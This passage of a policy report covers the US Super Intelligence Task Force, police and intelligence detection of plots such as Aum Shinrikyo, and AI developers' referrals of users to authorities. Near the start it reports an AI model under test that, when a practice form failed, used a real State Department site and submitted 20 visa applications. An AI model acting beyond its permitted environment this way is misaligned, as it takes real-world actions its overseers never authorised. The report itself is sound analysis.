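The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November, is separate from the law enforcement committee. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the task force will organise the department's AI cases, keep prosecutors from interfering with one another's work and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The FBI and the department's National Security Division both have seats, which gives investigators a regular route into the White House effort. The task force's founding memorandum lists foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies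 engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A lone attacker with a pathogen would fall under other unlawful conduct, but the drafters plainly did not have such a person in mind.

### What the Force had done by December 2026

The first case to reach the Force was an accident. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic reported this itself and that the department processed none of the applications.

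The Force's leaders responded by telling AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton said on 17 October that Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". He cites the visa applications as a reason the Force is considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*).

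By November the approach was softer. At a meeting on 12 November, members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical firms to report AI-powered cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relays a stronger version that an unnamed official gave Bloomberg, in which the Force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer. Both accounts describe reducing companies' legal risk, but they differ on whether the Force made a recommendation. Either way, the decision would rest with the agencies.

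A safe harbour of this kind could lead firms to report sooner, and hours matter in a cyberattack. But generous protection also gives them less reason to be careful. The Force has not yet explained publicly how it would protect a firm that reports promptly without also protecting one that was negligent.

On 3 December officials met the companies that signed the September accord and agreed on dates for safety measures. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of each company's board "will aim" to review compliance by then. The controls in the White House statement are meant to stop models from getting into computer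 systems in unexpected ways. They may well prevent another visa episode, but they do little to stop a customer from using a model to plan an attack.

By early December, the Force had a charter, three committees, a commissioned study and a timetable that companies had accepted voluntarily. The most practical guidance came from CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards body. The day after the first meeting, they published voluntary practices for handling AI incidents, which Hoefer describes. These permanent agencies had technical staff and could publish usable guidance while the temporary Force was still setting itself up.

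### What the Force cannot do

When Trump announced the Force, he did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* pointed out. Its conduct since then suggests it has few. CNA calls it "a group of advisers". Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing by AI companies. Participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV, and the accord the Force is helping to carry out is not legally binding.

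The Force can therefore ask a developer for information, but if the developer refuses, it has to persuade another agency to act under existing law. Hindustan Times reports that the Force's charter proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to report breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. A general duty of that kind would normally need an act of Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and the Force's short lifespan supports this criticism. Notizie.it reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, will decide whether to extend the Force or hand its tasks to another body.

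Unlike earlier coordinators, the Force's leaders report directly to Trump and Wiles, and several of them run agencies with real powers. If Ferguson thinks a company has misled the public about safety, he can take the matter back to the FTC, which can sue. That makes the Force useful for settling who does what while the president is paying attention, but it is poorly suited to work that must be done every night for years, such as reading incoming reports about suspicious users. The better test of the Force is whether it gives that job to a permanently staffed agency before February.

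### The United Kingdom's single strategy

The Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 sets out the British government's duties for natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks together. It divides the work under four headings: understand, prevent, detect and respond. The Cabinet Office coordinates this work, as it does other policy for the prime minister.

Each UK department handles its usual subject. The Home Office deals with terrorism, the UK Health Security Agency with human disease, and the environment department with animal and plant disease. The Ministry of Defence contributes its laboratory at Porton Down. The science department is responsible for biotechnology and AI, including UK AISI, so the officials who deal with DNA suppliers and those who test AI models answer to the same minister. In the US government, those two groups work in different departments.

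The strategy also committed the government to naming a minister who would answer to Parliament for all of it. This matters more than having a strategy, which the United States also has, having published biodefence strategies in 2018 and 2022. If a promised surveillance network is late, members of Parliament can ask that one minister why, whereas Congress would have to question several secretaries, each responsible for only part of the problem.

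The UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 reported in July 2024 that the country's arrangements for emergency planning had been "labyrinthine". It recommended that the Cabinet Office, rather than a lead department, take charge of emergencies that affect the whole country. Most of its evidence predated the 2023 strategy, but the criticism closely resembles GAO's complaint about the Health Department's committee. In both countries, a department with expertise in disease had struggled to direct departments with other priorities.

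The agencies' capacity is also a problem. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, warned in June 2025 that the environment department and its animal health agency would probably struggle with a severe outbreak of animal disease. The same month, the government announced £1 billion for the ageing laboratories at Weybridge that would diagnose such an outbreak.

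## How police and intelligence services find a plot

Police and intelligence services usually learn of a plot through a tip. A relative calls the police, a supplier reports an odd customer, or an intelligence service intercepts a message. Officials then have to compare the tip with other records and decide whether the law allows them to investigate further.

### From a tip to an investigation

In the United States, people can send tips to the FBI's national tip centre in West Virginia or to their local police. Under the process the FBI described in 2009, a police force sends a report of suspicious activity to its state or local fusion centre, where analysts look for a possible link to terrorism. If they find one, they can put the report into eGuardian, an unclassified system open to thousands of police staff. The FBI then copies it into Guardian, its internal system, and assigns it to a joint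 terrorism task force, where FBI agents work with officers from other agencies.

Agents check a tip mostly by searching databases for a name, address or telephone number. These searches find only records that share a detail with the tip. In the invented plot, an agent would have to look up who registered the customer's company to connect the sister's call with the DNA order.

The search also fails if nobody entered the other record. In an early audit of Guardian, published in 2008, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that FBI staff had not entered required threat information in almost half the cases it tested. An audit that old is weak evidence of how often this happens now.

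Staff may match a new tip to an earlier report and still not pass it on. In January 2018 a caller warned the tip centre that Nikolas Cruz, a teenager in Florida, had guns and might attack a school. The call-taker found an earlier report about him, spoke to a supervisor and closed the tip without sending it to the Miami office. Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland the next month.

What FBI agents may do depends on what they already know. With only a tip, they can search government records and interview people, and they don't necessarily have to keep a record of the search, according to *Based on a Vague Tip, the Feds Can Surveil Anyone* (2017) by The Intercept, which published the FBI's operations guide. To do more, they can open an assessment, which needs an authorised purpose, such as preventing a crime, but no particular factual basis (GAO, 2026). During an assessment, they can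 follow a person in public and send informants to collect information. To open an investigation, they need allegations, reports, facts or circumstances that suggest a crime or a threat to national security. They can then use undercover operations and, if a judge approves, searches and wiretaps.

The sister's call would justify an assessment at once. Agents could disagree about whether it justified an investigation, but with the supplier's report they would probably have enough to open one.

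Such a low threshold makes it easy to look into innocent people. The FBI relies on its staff to report their own breaches of the assessment rules, and according to GAO, the bureau itself thinks this undercounts them. Restore the Fourth's *AI Makes Surveillance Simple* (2026), a civil liberties group's paper, warns that audits would check whether a written justification exists, but not whether one drafted by AI is accurate. In 2004, an unfounded suspicion led the FBI to investigate Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, for bioterrorism. He had called an ambulance when his wife died, and police noticed the laboratory equipment he used in his art. His bacteria were harmless, and prosecutors charged him only with fraud over how he had obtained them. A judge threw out the case four years later.

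### What Japanese police knew about Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect that began as a yoga school in the 1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, but only about a dozen people around its leader, Shoko Asahara, carried out its attacks, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. On 20 March 1995 they released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 14 people and injuring thousands.

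Police had collected clues for more than five years. The clues below come mainly from Bleek, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) and *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who had directed criminal investigations at Japan's National Police Agency.

| Date | Clue | Who had it |
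|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | A lawyer who opposed Aum vanishes with his wife and baby son | Kanagawa police |
| Mid-1993 | Neighbours complain of foul fumes from an Aum building; police take samples but do not test them | Police in Tokyo |
| April 1994 | Lawyers report that Asahara has been preaching about sarin | Kanagawa police |
| June 1994 | Sarin kills residents of Matsumoto, close to the lodgings of judges hearing a case against Aum | Nagano police |
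| July 1994 | A strange odour spreads near Aum's rural compound; Aum refuses to let police in | Yamanashi police |
| August 1994 | An Aum affiliate turns out to have bought chemicals that can be used to make sarin | Nagano police |
| November 1994 | Soil from near the compound contains sarin residue | National Police Agency |

Each of these prefectural forces worked largely on its own. The Nagano police spent weeks suspecting a local resident of the Matsumoto attack, and police linked the attack to the compound only after the Kanagawa police told the National Police Agency about the fumes in late September. A Nagano detective then posed as a hiker picking wild vegetables and collected the soil, according to Schreiber (2026), a writer who was following Aum at the time.

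The laboratory result of 16 November, four months before the subway attack, gave the police agency strong evidence that somebody near the compound had handled a nerve agent. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025), based on interviews with Kakimi, reports that within nine days of the result his bureau had a plan to search Aum's buildings, using the confinement of a former nurse as grounds. On 15 December senior officials met for an hour and decided that a search was premature. In late February they approved a search for early March, but it slipped to 22 March. On 19 March officials from the national agency and the Tokyo force were still arguing about the arrangements.

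Jurisdiction caused much of the delay. Only the Tokyo police had enough detectives and equipment for a raid that large, but they could not take part because Aum had committed no known crime in Tokyo. That changed on 28 February, when Aum members abducted a notary's employee in the city. Commanders also feared for their officers' lives and needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency, now the defence ministry.

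Aum's religious status made officials more cautious. The sect had won legal recognition as a religious body in 1989 and, according to Schreiber, started more than 60 lawsuits in the following 18 months. Hughes (1998), in *Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, the Changing Nature of Terrorism*, writes that the Public Security Investigation Agency, which monitored extremists, had focused on communists during the Cold War. It had no section for religious groups and considered them outside its field. Some Japanese writers believe the security police had spies inside Aum, but Hughes treats this as conjecture.

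Lack of legal power is a weaker explanation. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that in the weeks after the attack, police arrested members for riding stolen bicycles and, in one case, for failing to return a library book. Arrests for such minor offenses before the attack would have looked like religious persecution, but police could have brought more serious charges then, because they already knew that a family was missing and that there was sarin in the soil.

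An earlier raid might have saved many lives, but if plans for one had leaked in December, Aum could have attacked then. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, Aum attacked the subway because it expected a raid. It had plenty of warning. A national newspaper reported the sarin residue on 1 January, a magazine reported four days before the attack that police were preparing a raid, and six of the sect's followers were serving in the Tokyo police. Kakimi regrets the indecision and told The Japan Times (2025) that "we were completely behind". Police needed to be better both at sharing what they knew with one another and at keeping it from Aum.

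### Why Aum failed in biology

Aum tried biological weapons before it relied on sarin. Bleek found that Aum worked seriously on two, the toxin that causes botulism and the bacterium that causes anthrax, and sprayed what it had made around Tokyo several times between 1990 and 1993. No one is known to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. This is probably because Aum never had a dangerous strain, and its anthrax was a type used in vaccines.

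The sect spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, so money was not the problem. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level but had little practical experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study based on interviews with the sect's members, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). This supports the sceptics' view of tacit knowledge, although Bleek warns against generalising from such a strange and often bungling group. A more careful or better-advised group might avoid some of its mistakes.

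The failures were also missed chances to catch the plotters. The untested samples of 1993 came from one of the anthrax releases. If a laboratory had tested them, police might have discovered a mass-casualty weapons programme a year before the Matsumoto attack.

No American agency was watching Aum either, although the sect had an office in New York and shopped for equipment in the United States. One counterterrorism officer told the Senate investigators that Aum was not on "anybody's radar screen". The investigators asked whether the country needed a single centre where analysts could see terrorism information from every source.

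### Getting secret intelligence to local police

Congress created such a center, the National Counterterrorism Center, in 2004 after another failure. Before September 2001, the CIA had learned that two of the future hijackers were connected to al-Qaeda, but it did not tell the FBI in time for agents to find them. The center's analysts can now read terrorism intelligence from the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and other agencies together. They also keep the government's main database of known and suspected international terrorists. The center cannot arrest anyone or run operations, and its main task does not include purely domestic terrorism. The brother in the garage had no foreign contacts, so finding him would be the FBI's job.

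Local police officers usually have no security clearance, so they cannot read secret reports. Joint terrorism task forces bring some of them into FBI offices and clear them. New York had the first task force in 1980, there were 35 before September 2001, and the FBI now counts about 200. For people without clearance, intelligence agencies can write a short unclassified version of a report that leaves out how they got the information. Fusion centres pass these versions on to police, fire and health departments, but removing enough detail to protect a source may leave a report too vague to act on.

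One weakness of the task forces is that an officer who reads a secret file may not be free to discuss it with his or her chief. In 2011 Russia warned the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who lived near Boston. The task force there opened an assessment, interviewed him, found no link to terrorism and closed the file. Two years later he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. Boston's police commissioner, Edward Davis, testified to Congress that nobody had told his department about the warning, although several of his officers were on the task force. The FBI answered that those officers could have looked it up. Davis also admitted that his department might have reached the same conclusion as the FBI.

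MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, recruits agents and intercepts messages but cannot arrest anyone. It therefore works with Counter Terrorism Policing, a national network of specialist police units based in the regions, and it opened its own regional offices after the London bombings of 2005. MI5 usually leads while a case is at the intelligence stage, and the police take over when they need evidence for a trial or have to make an arrest. Because the two organisations work together in the regions, a detective there can learn about a secret lead early and check it against local knowledge.

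The pairing still depends on how quickly MI5 officers pass on intelligence. The public inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, in which a suicide bomber killed 22 people, concluded in 2023 that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity to take action that might have prevented the attack. An officer had recognised that a piece of intelligence could matter to national security but did not write it up promptly.

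### Did fusion centres find terrorists?

Fusion centres were meant to connect the FBI with about 18,000 American police forces. States and cities run the roughly 80 centres, and Homeland Security supports them with grants and staff.

In October 2012 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a harsh bipartisan report on fusion centres. Its staff examined 610 draft intelligence reports that Homeland Security officers at the centres had filed over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The department's own reviewers had cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking privacy rules. Of the 386 unclassified reports that the department published, only 94 had any connection with terrorism. The investigators could not find a report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop an active plot. Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates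 Costly DHS Fusion Centers* noted that some drafts concerned lawful behaviour, such as a Muslim group's list of recommended books. The department could not say how much it had spent on the centres, and estimates ranged from under $300 million to $1.4 billion.

Homeland Security called the report outdated and inaccurate, and said it ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. The subcommittee's parent committee also objected, saying that fusion centres had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", in a statement quoted by Dansky (2012) of the American Civil Liberties Union. Officials had cited a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway as an example, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). That example is weak, because investigators found the plot through an intercepted e-mail and the Colorado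 fusion centre helped only after the FBI had started investigating.

The defenders fairly point out that the sample covered reports by federal officers posted to the centres and left out the telephone calls and local enquiries that take up much of the centres' time. But if this work was stopping attacks, the department should have been able to produce better examples. PolitiFact weighed both sides and concluded that the government had increased intelligence sharing but that its effectiveness remained in serious doubt.

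In 2013 GAO found that investigators were making more use of suspicious activity reports, but that the office running the reporting scheme was not measuring the effect on security. Fusion centres have since had at least one clear success at spotting danger. Before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, staff at the Washington, DC, centre saw online threats and alerted centres across the country, though the Capitol Police were still badly unprepared on the day. A proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would take its name from these centres, and its designers should decide in advance what result would count as success.

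### Tips from laboratories and suppliers

The FBI makes the first contact with suppliers. Since 2006 it has had a directorate for weapons of mass destruction, with a coordinator in each field office who gets to know local universities, laboratories and chemical firms. Coordinators explain what a suspicious order looks like and leave a direct contact. Typical signs are a customer who cannot say what a product is for, wants it sent to a home or storage unit, insists on an unusual form of payment, or asks for far more than the stated purpose requires.

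The best-known success came in February 2011. A chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI that Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, had tried to order a chemical that can be used in explosives. The freight company independently called the local police, because the order did not look commercial. Agents searched his flat and e-mails, found plans for bombings and arrested him within weeks. He is serving a life sentence.

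The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that several American firms became suspicious of Aum's front companies and that some sales fell through, while other firms asked no useful questions or did not care. A supplier that refuses an order without reporting it leaves the buyer free to try another supplier.

Fear of leaving a record can hinder a plot even when nobody reports anything. Bleek writes that Aum avoided ordering anthrax from the collections that supply laboratories because it worried police could trace the purchase. Aum ended up with a harmless strain, possibly from a contact at a university.

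Few recent cases involving toxins have come to light through checks on materials. In November 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and accused him of preparing ricin, a poison found in castor beans, for a group linked to Islamic State. Police say they stopped his car after a tip, found pistols, and learned about the ricin afterwards. By this account, his capture owed more to ordinary intelligence work than to any check on materials.

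The case of Axel Rudakubana, which came to court in Britain in January 2025, went much worse. He murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, when he was 17, and police who searched his home found ricin. He had bought the castor beans online. Between 2019 and 2021 his schools referred him three times to Prevent, the government programme that tries to turn people away from terrorism, and officials closed each referral. A review found that they had put too much weight on his lack of a clear ideology. The Japanese security agency made a similar error thirty years earlier, when it decided that a religious sect was outside its remit.

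Ricin does not spread from person to person, so neither case came near the scale of a catastrophe. But the cases suggest what the first signs of a more dangerous plot might be. Weapons, threats and violence at school were visible well before the poison was, just as Aum's kidnappings came before its sarin.

### Would a list of warning signs work for AI?

An FBI coordinator could visit an AI developer as easily as a chemical firm, but it is harder to decide what to ask the staff to look for. Some warning signs from chemical sales apply fairly well to AI use. For example, a user may claim to be a virologist but need help with a beginner's task, or may keep rewording a request after the model refuses. The closest equivalent of a suspicious order is probably a question about how to get past a supplier's checks, since few honest researchers need to know that.

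These signs are less reliable than an order for a dangerous material, because the buyer has spent money and given an address. Suppliers' lists also draw on decades of criminal cases, while developers have no known biological attack involving AI to learn from.

The number of false reports grows with the number of users. In an invented example, a chatbot has 500 million users, five of whom are planning an attack. Each year, one innocent user in 100,000 shows a particular warning sign. If the developer reported everyone who showed it, it would send about 5,000 reports a year to find at most five plotters. Requiring a second sign would shorten the list, but many people who were only curious would show both.

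A chemical firm can tell the FBI about an order in a few lines. An AI developer's first report could be equally short, with details such as the type of warning sign, the date and an account identifier. The developer could hold back the conversation until agents had legal grounds to demand it. Agents could still check whether the same person appeared in Guardian or in a supplier's report. But a report that somebody asked about a disease is nearly useless without context, so the developer would first need employees who can judge that context.

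Such a report is better sent to a task force than to a fusion centre, because a task force can investigate and has access to secret intelligence. The task force would also need the weapons coordinator's help, since most counterterrorism officers cannot tell a worrying question about viruses from a student's homework question.

American law gives little specific protection to people who report suspected plots. In 2007, after airline passengers were threatened with a lawsuit for reporting a group of imams, Congress protected people who in good faith report suspected terrorism against passenger transport. No comparable law covers an AI developer that reports a user's questions about pathogens, and the developer also faces legal limits on disclosing customers' messages. Those limits usually don't affect a chemical firm that reports a strange order.

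A report does not by itself oblige anyone to investigate. The FBI can assign a Guardian entry to a named squad and require a supervisor to approve its closure, so at least someone has to answer for the decision. This procedure would be worth copying when AI companies refer users to the authorities, but the supervisor should also have to search for supplier and health reports before closing the file.

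## When AI developers report users to the authorities

AI developers can read what their customers type, so they may notice a plot while the plotter is still learning, before a DNA supplier or a neighbour has anything to report. In the United States, a developer generally has no duty to tell the authorities about a suspected attack, so each company decides for itself when to report one.

### From a flag to a referral

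According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software scans what users write and how they behave, and flags possible breaches of the rules. Trained staff then read the flagged messages alongside the rest of the conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, which uses set criteria to rate the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In most cases, it instead bans or otherwise penalises the user and tells no one else.

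A ban takes one tool away from a plotter, who may open a new account or go to another company. It also reveals to the plotter that somebody noticed. Only a referral to the authorities lets an investigator compare the conversation with other evidence, such as an order for synthetic DNA or a relative's phone call.

OpenAI has lowered its threshold. In 2025 it said it "may" refer a case involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (quoted by Al-Sibai in Futurism). The 2026 policy drops "serious physical" and says OpenAI does notify the police. It also covers users who never mention a target, a method or a time.

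Google's policy on government requests lets the company give information to an agency if it reasonably believes this can "prevent someone from dying or from suffering serious physical harm". Its examples include bomb threats and school shootings. Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities for safety reasons, even if the danger was not imminent. Neither policy commits the company to calling the police about something its own staff have found. Anthropic does contact the authorities about computer crime, as it did over the extortion scheme and the espionage campaign described earlier.

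The "imminent" standard works for a shooting, which a person can plan and carry out in a weekend, but works poorly for a biological attack, where the plotter may spend months failing at basic laboratory work. Such a person could be serious about an attack and still pose no imminent danger, and by the time the danger was imminent, the conversations might have stopped. OpenAI said separately in 2025 that it might notify the police of "egregious" biological misuse. That is a better test for a slow plot, but OpenAI did not define the term.

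Outsiders cannot easily check how a company applies such words in its referral policy. The same problem affects the policies in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve developers' policies of this kind and found that most used phrases such as "as appropriate" about important decisions, which made it hard to tell whether the developers had kept their commitments.

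Few figures exist on developers' reports to the authorities. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. As Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It claimed that referrals were disrupting violent plots and linked to two news reports as support, one of them about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

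The other concerned a farmer in Brazil, whom police accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was released with an electronic tag on 13 August after 54 days in custody, which puts his arrest in June, so the referral was not one of the 200. He denies guilt. The case does show that a referral can reach someone in another country who is able to act on it.

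### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,000 in British Columbia. About 25 others were injured. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that software flagged the account in June 2025 and that staff reviewed it both for rule violations and for possible referral to the authorities. They banned the user but found no "credible and imminent planning". Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Open AI sperrte Konto der Kanada-Verdächtigen acht Monate vor Amoklauf*, citing the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources, adds that the user had described gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated the case, some of whom urged managers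 to alert the police.

In a statement reported in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI said it held back from reporting because an unannounced police visit can distress the account holder and reporting too readily raises privacy concerns. These are sound reasons for having a threshold, but they don't settle whether this case should have met it. CityNews also reports that the gaming company Roblox had banned the shooter over a game that encouraged players to go on a virtual shooting spree, and that she had posted elsewhere about psychotic breaks and mass shooters. Each company saw only some of this activity, and either closed an account or did nothing.

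Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Canadian police would have received it eight months earlier, and it would have described violent scenarios that, according to OpenAI, showed no sign of a plan. The case would be easier to judge if OpenAI published how many other users it banned for similar conversations that year and how many of them later hurt someone.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago" with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing, and that it would have referred the account under the new criteria. If the change came before February, as her wording suggests, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to people it had already banned. The letter does not mention any such review. Rechecking old bans whenever the criteria change would be an easy precaution, because staff have already read the conversations.

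The letter also revealed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her. OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, to review its software's thresholds periodically and to set up a direct contact for Canadian police. The direct contact is probably the most useful of these changes, since a report sent to a general inquiry desk may wait for days.

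Changes in Canada have been slower. In March, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to apologise and to help the province draft recommendations for federal standards on reporting users, according to The Canadian Press' *Calls to ban AI & social media for youth are growing* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that Altman later apologised publicly. But in late September the province's attorney general was still asking the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that somebody could be held accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

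British Columbia also sued OpenAI that month. According to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, the province claims that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the killings, and wants OpenAI to release the conversations and pay for a new school. The planning claim contradicts OpenAI's statement that it saw no credible planning. The conversations could show which is right, but OpenAI is challenging a separate order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

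On 30 October OpenAI announced further safeguards. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations with users who seem fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause their accounts if this keeps happening (CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*). Rijo adds that OpenAI will publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not said which figures it will include. This probably matters, because *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. The paper recommended promises specific enough for the public to verify.

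### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The following month federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park, of Washington state, with supplying a large quantity of explosive material to Bartkus. Park died in custody a few weeks later.

An FBI agent wrote in an affidavit in Park's case that records from an AI chat application showed Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions. He did this research a few days before Park came to stay with him and nearly four months before the attack. The agent did not name the application, and nothing in the public record shows that its maker noticed the questions at the time. Investigators apparently found the records only once they were investigating Bartkus for the bombing.

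Similar information was available elsewhere and Bartkus had a supplier, so the affidavit doesn't show that AI made the bombing possible. But chatbot conversations may contain early evidence of a plot, as his questions did. The shipments of material were also evidence, and a company that saw both the shipments and the questions would have had a much stronger reason to call the police than one that saw only the questions.

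### What the law permits and requires

The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, described earlier, applies whether a provider refers a user on its own initiative or responds to a police request. OpenAI (2026) applies almost the same test in its policy on government requests. Emergency requests are still rare. OpenAI received ten in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 such requests for the first half of 2026.

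Other exceptions are narrower than they look. A provider may give the police messages about a crime if it came across them inadvertently, but a company that deliberately scans for danger can hardly claim that it did. A provider may also disclose messages to protect its own rights or property. This could cover messages from a criminal who uses the company's service to break into computers, but it would be a stretch to apply it to messages from a customer who asks about a disease. The Act protects companies that disclose within its terms, so the legal risk is that a company wrongly decides an exception applies.

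American law generally does not require people to report a crime that someone else is planning, though there are exceptions for certain professions. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A plaintiff could ask a court to extend this duty to AI developers, but a therapist, unlike a developer, knows the patient and is trained to assess him. New state laws in California and New York require developers to report serious incidents involving their models, but this is different from reporting users.

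Two European laws may require AI developers or their staff to report users. In the United Kingdom, it is a crime to withhold, without a reasonable excuse, information that one believes might materially help to prevent an act of terrorism. This applies to anyone, so it could apply to a reviewer in London who believed that a user was planning an attack. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content. Neither law requires the danger to be imminent, so both suit plots that develop slowly better than the American exception does.

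Congress could impose a similar duty, but also ordering companies to search for plotters would raise a Fourth Amendment problem. The amendment binds only the government, so the police can usually use what a company finds when it scans its service for its own reasons. But if a statute compels the scanning, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railways were subject to the amendment because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. Scanning a billion people's conversations without warrants would be hard to defend under that reasoning, and judges could exclude the evidence from a plotter's trial.

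Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that police needed one to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material, because no Google employee had looked at those files first. Other appeals courts have disagreed. If a developer forwards a conversation based only on an automated flag, police could likewise need a warrant to read it, so an employee should read whatever the developer sends before it goes out.

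### How many false alarms?

A hypothetical example shows how important the second stage of review is. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 120 of whom are plotting an attack. A filter flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then examine each flagged user and uphold the flags on 95% of the plotters and 0.1% of the others. The reviewers' mistakes are independent of the filter's.

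| Stage | Plotters | Innocent users | Proportion who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the filter | 119 | 1.2 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| After human review | 113 | 1,200 | about 9% |

Nearly everyone the filter flags is innocent, and reporting them all would overwhelm the police. The second review narrows the group to about 1,300 people, with roughly eleven innocent people for every plotter. Many people would accept that ratio when investigating a possible mass-casualty attack if the first step were a discreet check of records, but not if it were an armed raid.

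The review itself is affordable. If each case takes ten minutes, 1.2 million cases would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 full-time reviewers.

The least realistic assumption is that the reviewers' errors are independent of the filter's. Reviewers read the same words as the filter, and a convincing scene from a thriller may fool both. If reviewers passed 5% of the false alarms instead of 0.1%, about 60,000 innocent users would remain, and only one in 500 of the people remaining would be a plotter. Reviewers' errors are more independent when they have different evidence from the filter, such as the user's history or a report from a supplier.

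The 99% figure is also optimistic. Because developers lack real cases, they have to test a filter on invented conversations, and a careful plotter would try not to resemble those. The number of plotters is a guess too. If there were 12 instead of 120, plotters would make up less than 1% of the people left after both stages.

### What banks' reports have achieved

American banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve crime. They send these suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury office, which keeps them in a database that investigators can search. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over a report and forbids it to tell the customer about the report. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023.

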